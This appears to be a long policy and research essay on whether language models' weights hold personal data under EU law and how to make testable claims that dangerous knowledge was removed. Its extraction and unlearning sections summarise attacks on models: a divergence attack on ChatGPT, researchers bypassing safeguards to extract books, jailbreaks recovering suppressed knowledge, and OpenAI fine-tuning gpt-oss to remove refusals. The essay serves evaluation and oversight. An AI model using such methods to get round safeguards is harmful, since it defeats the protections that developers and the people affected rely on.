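The HmbBfDI's main argument is that nothing in a model's weights relates to a person. The name Mia Müller, for instance, becomes four tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns, among much else, that "ller" often follows "Mü". In the HmbBfDI's view, neither the tokens nor the learned relationships between them refer to Mia Müller. An IP address or a vehicle identification number is different because its function is to point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person. If nothing in the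 weights relates to a person, it doesn't matter what means anybody has of identifying people. The HmbBfDI added that the Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion by comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregated results.

This argument would also exclude ordinary text files from the definition of personal data. A text file stores the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" as numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter refers to her either. The file is personal data because ordinary software can turn the numbers back into the sentence. The HmbBfDI considered a similar comparison with encrypted files and replied that no key restores all of a model's training data. That is true, but the law does not require all of the data to be recoverable, and one recovered sentence about one person can be enough.

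The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) described the prompt as the means of identification and argued that each application needs its own assessment of whether somebody is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised personal data could itself be personal data, and that information keeps its legal protection even if it is public.

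The HmbBfDI also made an argument about effort, which fits the usual legal test better. It accepted that attacks had made models reproduce training data, including information about people. But designing an attack takes expertise and time, and the attacker needs the original training data to tell a real record from an invented one. Bypassing technical protections might also be a crime in Germany. Under *Breyer*, means of identifying someone do not normally count if they are unlawful or take disproportionate effort.

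These are factual claims, and they will not hold for every model. For example, an attacker may not need the training data to check a result. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that people can verify phone numbers and credit card numbers by other means.

If the HmbBfDI is right, people can demand the correction or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A company could use a model lawfully even if its developer had trained it unlawfully. Under the EDPB's approach, a company deploying somebody else's model that still holds personal data should check how the developer obtained the data. The law firm Simmons & Simmons comments in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that such checks would take considerable effort.

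National authorities are supposed to take "utmost account" of the Opinion, but it does not bind the courts. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a copyright case that raised a similar question, a German court found that a work memorised in a model's weights can be an infringing copy, according to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Extracting books from production language models*. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights are too abstract to contain a text, though it does not settle what personal data is.

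### Early extraction attacks

Researchers can measure how much effort extraction takes. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They generated 600,000 passages and then searched for memorised ones. High probability was a poor guide on its own, because GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over. They therefore looked for passages that GPT-2 predicted much better than a comparison method did, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or an ordinary file-compression program.

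"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes a test of 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that might have been memorised. The researchers searched for them on the web, and OpenAI then checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised, including 46 with the names of individuals who were not in the news and 32 with contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. Some of the extracted text had appeared in only one training document. The web searches were fairly easy, which weakens the HmbBfDI's point about needing the original data, but only for models trained on public text, because an outsider could not check a private email in this way.

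Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from several models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. ChatGPT was harder to attack because its developer had trained it to behave as an assistant, which suppressed the memorised text but did not remove it. They found an attack that made ChatGPT stop behaving as an assistant and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate.

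The HmbBfDI cites a cost of about 200 dollars for 25 million queries, but objects that this leaves out expertise, working time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The objection is fair if the figure is taken as the cost of inventing an attack, but someone who repeats a published attack avoids much of that work. Developers often block known attacks on a hosted service, as the HmbBfDI also notes, but they cannot do this for weights people have already downloaded.

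### The probability of extracting a passage

To test for memorisation, researchers usually take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. They make one attempt, using greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable token at every step.

Hayes and colleagues show how this can miss memorised text. In one example, the most probable token matched the training text for 36 tokens in a row. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Chatbots normally pick at random from the likely tokens, favouring the more probable ones. With this kind of sampling, the same model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

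Probabilistic extraction measures that percentage directly. The probability $p$ of producing a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the correct tokens before it. Calculating $p$ takes a single run through the model and no sampling, but the tester needs the token probabilities, which hosted services often withhold. The product shrinks quickly, so if every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, $p$ is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Even a $p$ of 0.1% for a passage of this length requires an average of about 87% per token, which is very unusual for text the model has not memorised.

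An attacker can try more than once. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that the passage appears at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a passage that the model produces once in 1,000 tries on average, 1,000 queries give

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The result is 63% rather than 100% because the passage appears several times in some sets of 1,000 queries and not at all in others. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 queries. The formula assumes that the model and prompt stay the same and that each attempt involves a fresh random choice. With greedy decoding, repeating the query does not raise the chance. If 1,000 people each send the prompt once, they have the same 63% chance between them as one person who sends it 1,000 times, so a limit on queries per user does not limit the total risk.

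Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data of a small open model, Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while sampling could extract 9.04% with enough queries. But the usual test can also exaggerate the risk from a casual user. If extraction has to be 99.9% certain, an attacker needs about 170 queries per email to match the greedy result by sampling.

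They suggest setting the tolerable risk according to how many queries an attacker can make, which a hosted service could limit. This is a numerical version of the legal test of cost and time.

### Books in model weights

An average extraction rate can hide individual works that a model has memorised almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each point, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

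Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Yet it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The table compares the Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by one of the writers who sued Meta. It shows how much of each book is covered by passages that Llama 3.1 70B produces at least as often as each stated frequency.

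| Book | 1 in 100 tries | 1 in 10 tries | 1 in 2 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The researchers then gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue, feeding its own output back in. They supplied nothing else from the book except chapter headings, and the model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

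The control used books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold, so the high scores for older books are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The average of 0.6% would therefore be no defence under the EDPB's standard. Likewise, a removal claim that covers many facts is false if a user can still get one of them.

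Hosted models can also reproduce books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues asked four of them to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening. Given a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards on the other two models, and recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Across all the books they tested, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

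At least for a very famous book, these results contradict the HmbBfDI's claim that reproduction typically requires a targeted attack. They are weaker evidence about private individuals, because people have copied and quoted *Harry Potter* widely online and models memorise repeated text more readily.

### Memorised but out of reach

A model can sometimes correctly complete a sentence it has never seen because the ending is predictable. To separate this from memorisation, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared training text with similar text that the model could not have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from later entries.

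When the model had to supply ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of unseen passages. Predictable text could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match was much stronger evidence of memorisation. However, the model may still have memorised a passage that it fails to produce.

Cooper and colleagues also found that ordinary queries are unlikely to extract much of the memorised text. Compared with a later novel by the same author, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was more probable in Llama 3.1 70B than predictability could explain. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that each had at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries. Some passages that showed evidence of memorisation had probabilities near $10^{-21}$. By the formula above, producing one of these would take about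 $3 \times 10^{21}$ queries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 queries a second.

In the EDPB's terms, such text may be absorbed in the weights even though the likelihood of obtaining it through queries is insignificant. Direct access to the weights has to be assessed separately, because someone who has them does not have to rely on random sampling. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for the most probable continuations, using about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples. Such a search can sometimes find on the first attempt a passage that random sampling would produce only once in 1,000 attempts. The formula measures the effort required by one method of attack, and another method may require much less.

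### From exact text to general knowledge

Requiring an exact match makes extraction look rarer than it is. In their search study, Cooper and colleagues also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five token changes. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, this raised the extraction rate from 1.42% to 2.57%. Greedy decoding with an exact match gave 0.61%. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing these changes added 1,606 passages, of which 1,289 had no chance of appearing word for word under the sampling method used. One passage differed from the book only by a space after a dash.

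Allowing even small differences makes the calculation much harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{12}$ ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, too many to check them all.

Knowledge can be expressed in even more ways, and counting changed tokens is a poor test of whether an answer is right. A dairy worker would learn the same thing from "heat the milk to 72°C for 15 seconds" and "keep it at 162 degrees Fahrenheit for a quarter of a minute", although the two have few words in common. Changing 72 to 27 barely alters the text but makes the instruction useless. Testing for knowledge therefore requires a person or program that can judge whether an answer is correct.

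The formula still works if $p$ stands for the probability of a correct answer in any wording, and Hayes and colleagues suggest adapting their method to harmful content. But a tester would usually have to estimate $p$ by generating many answers and grading them. Even for near-exact text, where grading is automatic, Cooper and colleagues say a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples when $p$ is 0.1%.

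A correct answer is also less useful if the attacker cannot recognise it. An attacker looking for a phone number can call each candidate, but one who gets 1,000 different versions of a laboratory procedure may have no practical way to tell which one is right. Repeated queries therefore help most when answers are easy to check, or when the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

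The comparison with unseen text carries over less well to removal claims, because it is designed to show whether a model memorised something from its training data. Carlini and colleagues, for example, did not want to count GPT-2 completing a San Francisco address with a correct zip code as unintended memorisation, because such facts are widely available. For a removal claim, it makes little difference whether the model memorised a fact from one document, learned it from thousands, or worked it out from other facts, because the user gets the answer in each case. An assessor of a removal claim therefore has to count predictable answers that an extraction study may rightly discount.

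Verbatim tests are therefore better at refuting a removal claim than at supporting one. If a model recites a passage containing knowledge the developer says was removed, the claim is false for anyone with that form of access. But a model that cannot recite the passage may still give the same facts in other words.

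## Stating a removal claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a developer announces, "We have removed dangerous virology knowledge from our model." Nobody can refute this as it stands. If a tester gets the model to explain how a virus could spread more easily, the developer can reply that it meant other knowledge, that the tester used an old version, or that no customer would try as hard as the tester did.

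The word "removed" is also ambiguous. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", separates deleting specified training data from controlling what a model may output. Deletion succeeds if the model matches one retrained without the data, while control succeeds if the model complies with a chosen policy. Misleading labels are a concern in data protection too, where the EDPB's draft guidelines tell controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. For dangerous knowledge, at least four definitions of removal are in use, and a model can meet one and fail another.

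### The model stops giving the answers

The simplest definition concerns behaviour. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives a formal version. Let $k$ be a piece of knowledge and $Y(k)$ the set of all responses that reveal it. For every query $x$ and every $k$ on the developer's list, the response $y$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[\,y \in Y(k) \mid x\,] \le \tau$$

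where $\tau$ is a small tolerance, and the model's other abilities should stay about the same. Because $Y(k)$ includes paraphrases, a model cannot pass just by changing the wording.

For a hosted service, this is close to what the developer wants to promise. But nobody can try every query, so a test supports the claim only for the queries tried. Ren and colleagues describe a model that, after unlearning by gradient ascent, answered a question wrongly when given all of it but correctly when given only part. In another experiment, researchers without access to the weights recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to their prompts. The tolerance must also allow for repeated attempts, since even a small chance of success per query adds up over many queries.

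Good behaviour is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) distinguishes the layers that build a model's internal representation of a text from the decoder that turns that representation into words. A developer can make the decoder insensitive to an answer that the earlier layers still encode. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports unlearning methods that cut accuracy on the targeted material to 0% but left that material fully restorable.

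### The model is close to one retrained without the data

Researchers who work on deletion requests use a stricter definition, based on the ideal of retraining without the forget set. Training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the texts, so each run produces a slightly different model. The definition therefore compares the range of models that unlearning might produce with the range that retraining might produce.

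Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out as follows. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, $A$ the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning method. $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

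$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

$R$ can stand for any property, such as giving the right answer to a certain question. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero. If 10% of retrained models have the property, then at most about 11% of unlearned models can have it. A small positive $\delta$ raises this limit slightly. When both numbers are zero, the two ranges are identical, which is exact unlearning.

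$\varepsilon$ also limits how well an observer can tell whether a model came from unlearning or retraining. If both are equally likely and $\delta$ is zero, an observer who receives one model can answer correctly at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This limit is about 52% for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 73% for 1 and 99% for 5.

This guarantee is strong because it holds for any test, including one that starts with fine-tuning. Any attack works at most slightly more often on the unlearned model than on a retrained one. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the same inequalities define differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. Differential privacy, however, compares results from any two datasets that differ in one record, rather than an unlearned model with a retrained one.

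An unlearning method is certified if somebody has proved that it satisfies the inequalities. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most of these proofs require a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Only a few recent methods avoid this assumption. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no existing method for language models reliably matches retraining.

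Sarmasarkar and colleagues also devised an audit that can refute a claimed $\varepsilon$. They include a random half of a pool of candidate batches in a model's training data, apply the unlearning method to those batches, and have an auditor guess from the final model which batches were included. If the guesses reliably beat chance over many runs, they give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, two methods with proofs had very small lower bounds. For methods without proofs, including gradient ascent, the bounds often exceeded 50. At $\varepsilon = 50$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the inequalities rule out almost nothing. A small lower bound is weaker evidence than a large one, because a better auditor might have guessed more batches correctly.

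Nobody can tell from a finished model alone whether it meets this definition. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that training with and without a given record can lead to practically the same weights, because different small batches of examples can shift the weights in the same way. A dishonest developer could rewrite its training log with substitute batches and present the unchanged model as one that never used the record. They conclude that a developer's claim can be audited only if it is about the procedure the developer ran. This problem is more serious for a person who wants their data deleted than for an assessor of dangerous knowledge, who can still refute a removal claim by getting the knowledge out of the model.

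### Removing data and preventing outputs

A model retrained without the forget set may still contain the knowledge the developer wanted to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it no longer recognises the star. They call removing the effect of the forget set alone "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole body of knowledge. The right comparison for unlearning is a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all training examples of that knowledge.

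A developer could therefore untrain 100 papers on a virus perfectly and leave the model's knowledge of the virus almost unchanged, because thousands of other papers cover it. Removing dangerous knowledge requires $S^{\text{full}}$, but Triantafillou and colleagues admit that this set may be impossible to list. For broad abilities, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that removing data doesn't necessarily prevent a model from producing similar outputs. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of him. Similarly, someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from school chemistry, but a developer who removed all school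 chemistry would remove far too much.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge, for example by pasting a recipe found elsewhere into the prompt and asking the model to explain the difficult steps. Conversely, an output filter can block an answer that is still in the weights. The claims "We excluded these documents" and "the model will not give this answer" therefore need separate evidence.

### The weights carry no information about the answer

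Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the knowledge itself, not the documents that contain it. They use the example of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but if it had been 1949, the training texts would have given that year. If unlearning has removed the answer, the model's weights in these two cases may differ by chance, but they should not differ predictably because of the answer.

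Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The condition is

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two equally likely answers leave one bit of uncertainty. If some way of reading the weights always gives the right year, the weights carry the whole bit. If the best reading is right 75% of the time, they carry at least 0.19 bits. The mutual information is zero only if no reading does better than a coin toss.

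This condition catches a failure that a behavioural test misses. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to always answer 1949. The model never gives the right year, but if the right year had been 1949, the same method would have taught it to answer 1948. Anyone who knows the method can therefore work out the right year from the model's wrong answer.

Deeb and Roger limit the condition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge can rule out some answers, such as the WHO having been founded a million years ago. They also say that their evaluation does not cover abilities such as writing code. Testers have to estimate the mutual information because they cannot rerun history with a different founding date. Deeb and Roger estimate it by fine-tuning a model on some of the removed facts and checking whether it recovers others. A high recovery rate shows that information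 remained, but a low rate does not prove that the information was removed.

A model's internal activity gives another estimate of how much knowledge remains. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about an answer the original and unlearned models still share in their representations. Such measurements can miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models find little knowledge, although jailbreaks still work on those models.

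Mutual information also doesn't depend on how much effort extraction takes. If extracting an answer from the weights would take centuries of computing, the weights still contain it, whereas under *Breyer* a method of identification that takes disproportionate time doesn't count. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require less than complete removal. They still prefer complete removal as the target because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and people tend to overestimate it.

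### No listed attacker can recover it

Under the definition closest to the law's approach, the developer lists the attackers, describes each one's access, data and resources, and claims that none of them can recover more than a stated amount of the knowledge. Any listed attacker who recovers more refutes the claim. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in many commercial settings, as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge under expected conditions of use. This definition lets a developer claim suppression without claiming that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

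The claim covers only the people on the list, and a new method of attack can make it out of date. A tester could also wrongly conclude that a removal failed when the attacker has in fact supplied the answer. Soft token attacks adjust the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model until the model produces a chosen answer. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers found that these attacks can make a model produce knowledge it has never seen.

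The table applies the four definitions to the WHO's founding date, with an imaginary training set in which 50 documents give it.

| Model | Stops giving the date | Close to retraining | No information in the weights | No listed attacker recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fine-tuned to refuse the question | Yes, for ordinary queries | No | No | Only if the list leaves out people who can get round the refusal |
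| Retrained without one of the 50 documents | No | Yes, for that document | No | No |
| All weights replaced with random numbers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained without anything that reveals the date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model with random weights passes three of the tests but is useless, so a developer should also report how well its own model still does on other subjects.

### The comparison with and without the data

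The EDPB's No Inference criterion raises a similar problem, because the assessor has to know whether an inference about a person relies on that person's record. Paragraph 71 of the draft guidelines gives three ways to find out. The best is to trace how somebody reached the inference. If that is impossible, for example because an opaque program made it, the assessor can produce the data once from the original dataset and once from a copy without the person's records, then compare what the two versions reveal. If the original dataset no longer exists, the assessor can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

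A footnote states the second method more formally. Let $D$ be a dataset that includes John Smith, $D'$ the same dataset without him, and $A$ the anonymisation process. If a prediction about John Smith works equally well with $A(D)$ and $A(D')$, it cannot depend on his data, because $D'$ contains none. For example, a hospital's published figures might suggest that smokers like him often have lung disease, and they would suggest this without his record too. But if the figures reveal that he has the disease only when his record is included, they relate to him.

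A reference model serves the same purpose. It is $A(D')$, where $A$ is the training algorithm and $D'$ is the training data without the dangerous material. Suppose a tester attacks both models in the same way, and the unlearned model then correctly answers 45% of the questions on the removed material, while the reference model answers 30%. Guessing, general knowledge and anything the attack itself supplied can account for the 30%. The 15-point difference is evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of that material.

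The parallel is limited, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when the reference model can also give it. The comparison shows only whether the removal worked, so a claim about safety also needs an absolute limit.

The timing of the comparison also matters. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. (They call the English-only model an "oracle" and use "reference model" for the original.) They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. They then trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, and the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. The models had only 100 million weights, but the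 result shows that matching outputs do not prove removal. For an open-weight model, the tester should therefore compare the two models after the attack as well as before it.

The reference model must not have seen the data at any stage. In *Suppression or Deletion*, even retrained models regained high accuracy because the retraining had not removed knowledge from an earlier phase.

Developers often have no reference model, since training a large model twice is very expensive. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested whether fixed pass marks could replace one. A model retrained without the facts met the pass marks in only 1 of 45 settings, so they were not measuring removal. A screen based on rankings accepted the retrained model in 44 settings and rejected a model that had learned the facts in all 45, but it detected a form of suppression in only 35. A developer without a full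 reference model could train two smaller models, one with the data and one without, but should say that the comparison is indirect.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

The developer in the opening example could replace its announcement with something like this. The model, the numbers and the annexes are invented.

> This claim concerns version 2.1 of Model X, whose weights we intend to publish, as tested on 1 December 2026. It covers the 1,000 virology facts in Annex A. Annex B describes two attackers, one who only sends queries and one who fine-tunes the weights on related texts with up to 10,000 dollars of computing. Neither attacker has the facts in Annex A. Neither can raise Model X's accuracy on questions about these facts to more than 5 percentage points above the accuracy the same attacker can reach with reference model R, which we trained in the same way but without the documents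 described in Annex C. For the 20 facts marked as critical, each prompt in the attackers' test set produces the correct answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, regardless of how often R produces it. The claim does not cover help with information that a user puts in the prompt.

Annex A defines "dangerous virology knowledge", but publishing it could help the people the developer is worried about. The developer could instead show the annex only to the assessor and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that nobody can change it unnoticed after the test. The version number matters because any further training changes the weights. The form of release determines which attackers are relevant, and readers can tell from the date which attack methods the testers could have known about.

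A tester can now refute the claim. Suppose the reference model answers 30% of the questions after the attack and Model X answers 42%. With 1,000 questions and scores of roughly this size, chance can explain a difference of about 4 points either way, so a 12-point gap contradicts the claim. A 5-point gap would be inconclusive. With only 100 questions, chance could explain a difference of about 13 points, including the 12-point gap.

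The separate limit for critical facts is needed because a model can reveal one of them even when its average rate of correct answers is low. For each prompt, 3,000 independent attempts without a correct answer would give 95% confidence that the model answers that prompt correctly less than once in 1,000 attempts. These attempts are evidence only about the prompts in the test set.

The EDPB expects controllers to document the anonymisation process, including the tests, and to keep that documentation. By analogy, the developer should keep the reference model, the attack settings and the full results so that others can repeat the comparison. Deeb and Roger recommend saying whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access. A developer that has only trained its hosted model to refuse could write: "On 1 December 2026, users who sent the prompts in Annex D to version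 2.1 of our hosted service got a correct answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. The knowledge may still be in the weights."

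## Choosing which attackers to assume

The invented claim for Model X lists two attackers. A developer could make such a claim easy to pass by choosing weak attackers, so an assessor needs a reason for each entry in an attacker profile, which sets out one attacker's access, data, skill, computing power, money and time. For personal data, the EDPB tells authorities in Opinion 28/2024 to check a developer's documentation for the threat model (who might attack, and how) behind its protective measures, and for a record of who tested the model, when and how thoroughly.

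The law's five objective factors are a good starting point for an attacker profile, although translating them into test settings again relies on analogy.

### From legal factors to test settings

An assessor of personal data considers how unusual and precise the records are. The equivalent for a model is to consider what kind of knowledge the developer says it removed. A single temperature, a long procedure and the ability to spot a mistake in someone else's procedure need different tests, and the same attacker may recover one but not another. After OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology, the model beat an expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

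The EDPB includes the model and its training procedure in this factor, so the removal method matters too. An attacker just has to undo the refusals if the developer only trained the model to refuse, but may have to teach the model the subject if the developer filtered the training data.

For an AI model, the equivalent of the context of release is the attacker's access to the model, which ranges from sending queries to holding the weights. One criterion in the EDPB's draft guidelines is whether restrictions on access are "effective and permanent", and for a hosted model they may not be permanent. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, gives an example in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened a hosted version of its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. British and American government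 institutes had released an assessment of the hosted version on 23 July, which four days later no longer covered everything an attacker could do. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should test it from the start against attackers who have them.

The "additional information" in the legal tests corresponds to the texts the attacker holds. For Netflix's film ratings, it was a public website with ratings by the same people. For a removal claim, it could be textbooks, research papers or exam questions on the subject. These texts must not include the held-out facts, because the test would then measure what the model can learn rather than what it has kept. But if anyone can find those facts with a web search, the assessor should record that, since removing them from the model protects less. To check this, Hadley's organisation ran web searches equivalent to each prompt, collected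 what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how much the model's answer added.

Cost and time become limits on the attacker's computing, money and labour. Each needs its own limit because one can't easily replace another. Anybody with a credit card can rent computing within minutes, but OpenAI notes that building some of its biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

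Available technology corresponds to the tools and attack methods the tester may use. These should include the best ones publicly known on the test date, plus a safety margin for later improvements.

### Four attacker profiles

The table shows these settings for four attackers. The numbers are illustrative, except for the million dollars in the last column, which follows OpenAI's assumption for gpt-oss. None of the four has the held-out facts.

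| Setting | User of a hosted service | Customer allowed to fine-tune | Small skilled group with open weights | Well-funded organisation or thief of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends text and reads answers | Can also upload training examples | Has the weights | Has the weights, perhaps also those from before unlearning |
| Texts held | What a web search finds | A few hundred examples on the subject | A large collection of textbooks and papers | Also unpublished data and texts written by specialists |
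| Skill | Can copy published prompts | Can follow a tutorial or direct an AI agent | Has fine-tuned models before | Comparable to an AI company's staff |
| Computing | 10,000 queries | 1,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars | 1 million dollars or more |
| Time | One month | One month | Three months | One year |

For a hosted model, the first and last columns are relevant, the last because somebody might steal the weights. The second is also relevant if the developer sells fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, all four kinds of people can get the weights, and they differ in skill and money.

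Even the weakest profile should include some persistence and some dishonesty. Hadley's organisation tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism, trying each request once with no follow-up. He calls the results a lower bound. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated an openly harmful purpose, and with 42% when the testers changed only the stated purpose to research. A profile of a hosted user who is always honest about their purpose would therefore miss much of the risk.

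The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone is useful for finding gaps. It includes rogue employees, investigative journalists, unethical companies, cybercriminals, and domestic and foreign intelligence agencies. It also includes friends and neighbours, who may know things about a person but have no access to the data and no idea how to analyse it. A retired virologist would be in a similar position with a language model. They may be unable to fine-tune it, but could choose the training texts for someone who can, and tell which of the model's answers are right.

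### OpenAI's worst-case attacker

The most detailed published attacker profile comes from OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". This is close to the legal idea of means reasonably likely to be used, although OpenAI does not refer to data protection law.

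OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do substantial further training but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played this role using the company's own training tools and most effective methods.

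The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal datasets, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. They also had another model insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. For computer security, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges.

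The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model available only as a hosted service, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Training on computer security made little difference. On simulated networks, the model completed none of the attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. It noted that that many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system. Whether a method takes disproportionate effort can therefore depend on what the attacker is doing.

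The profile is demanding, but it leaves out an attack that matters a great deal for a removal claim, which is training the model on the documents that were filtered out. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology from gpt-oss's training data, and it acknowledges that an attacker might gain more this way than by reinforcement learning, but it did not try it. OpenAI expected no easy gain because gpt-oss had seen only about half as much of some biology data as the similar model o4-mini, yet scored about as well on biology. That suggests that halving ordinary biology data has little effect, which is weak evidence about restoring the most dangerous documents. The study supports a claim that an attacker with this profile could not make gpt-oss highly capable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the filtered knowledge was missing or how easily someone could put it back.

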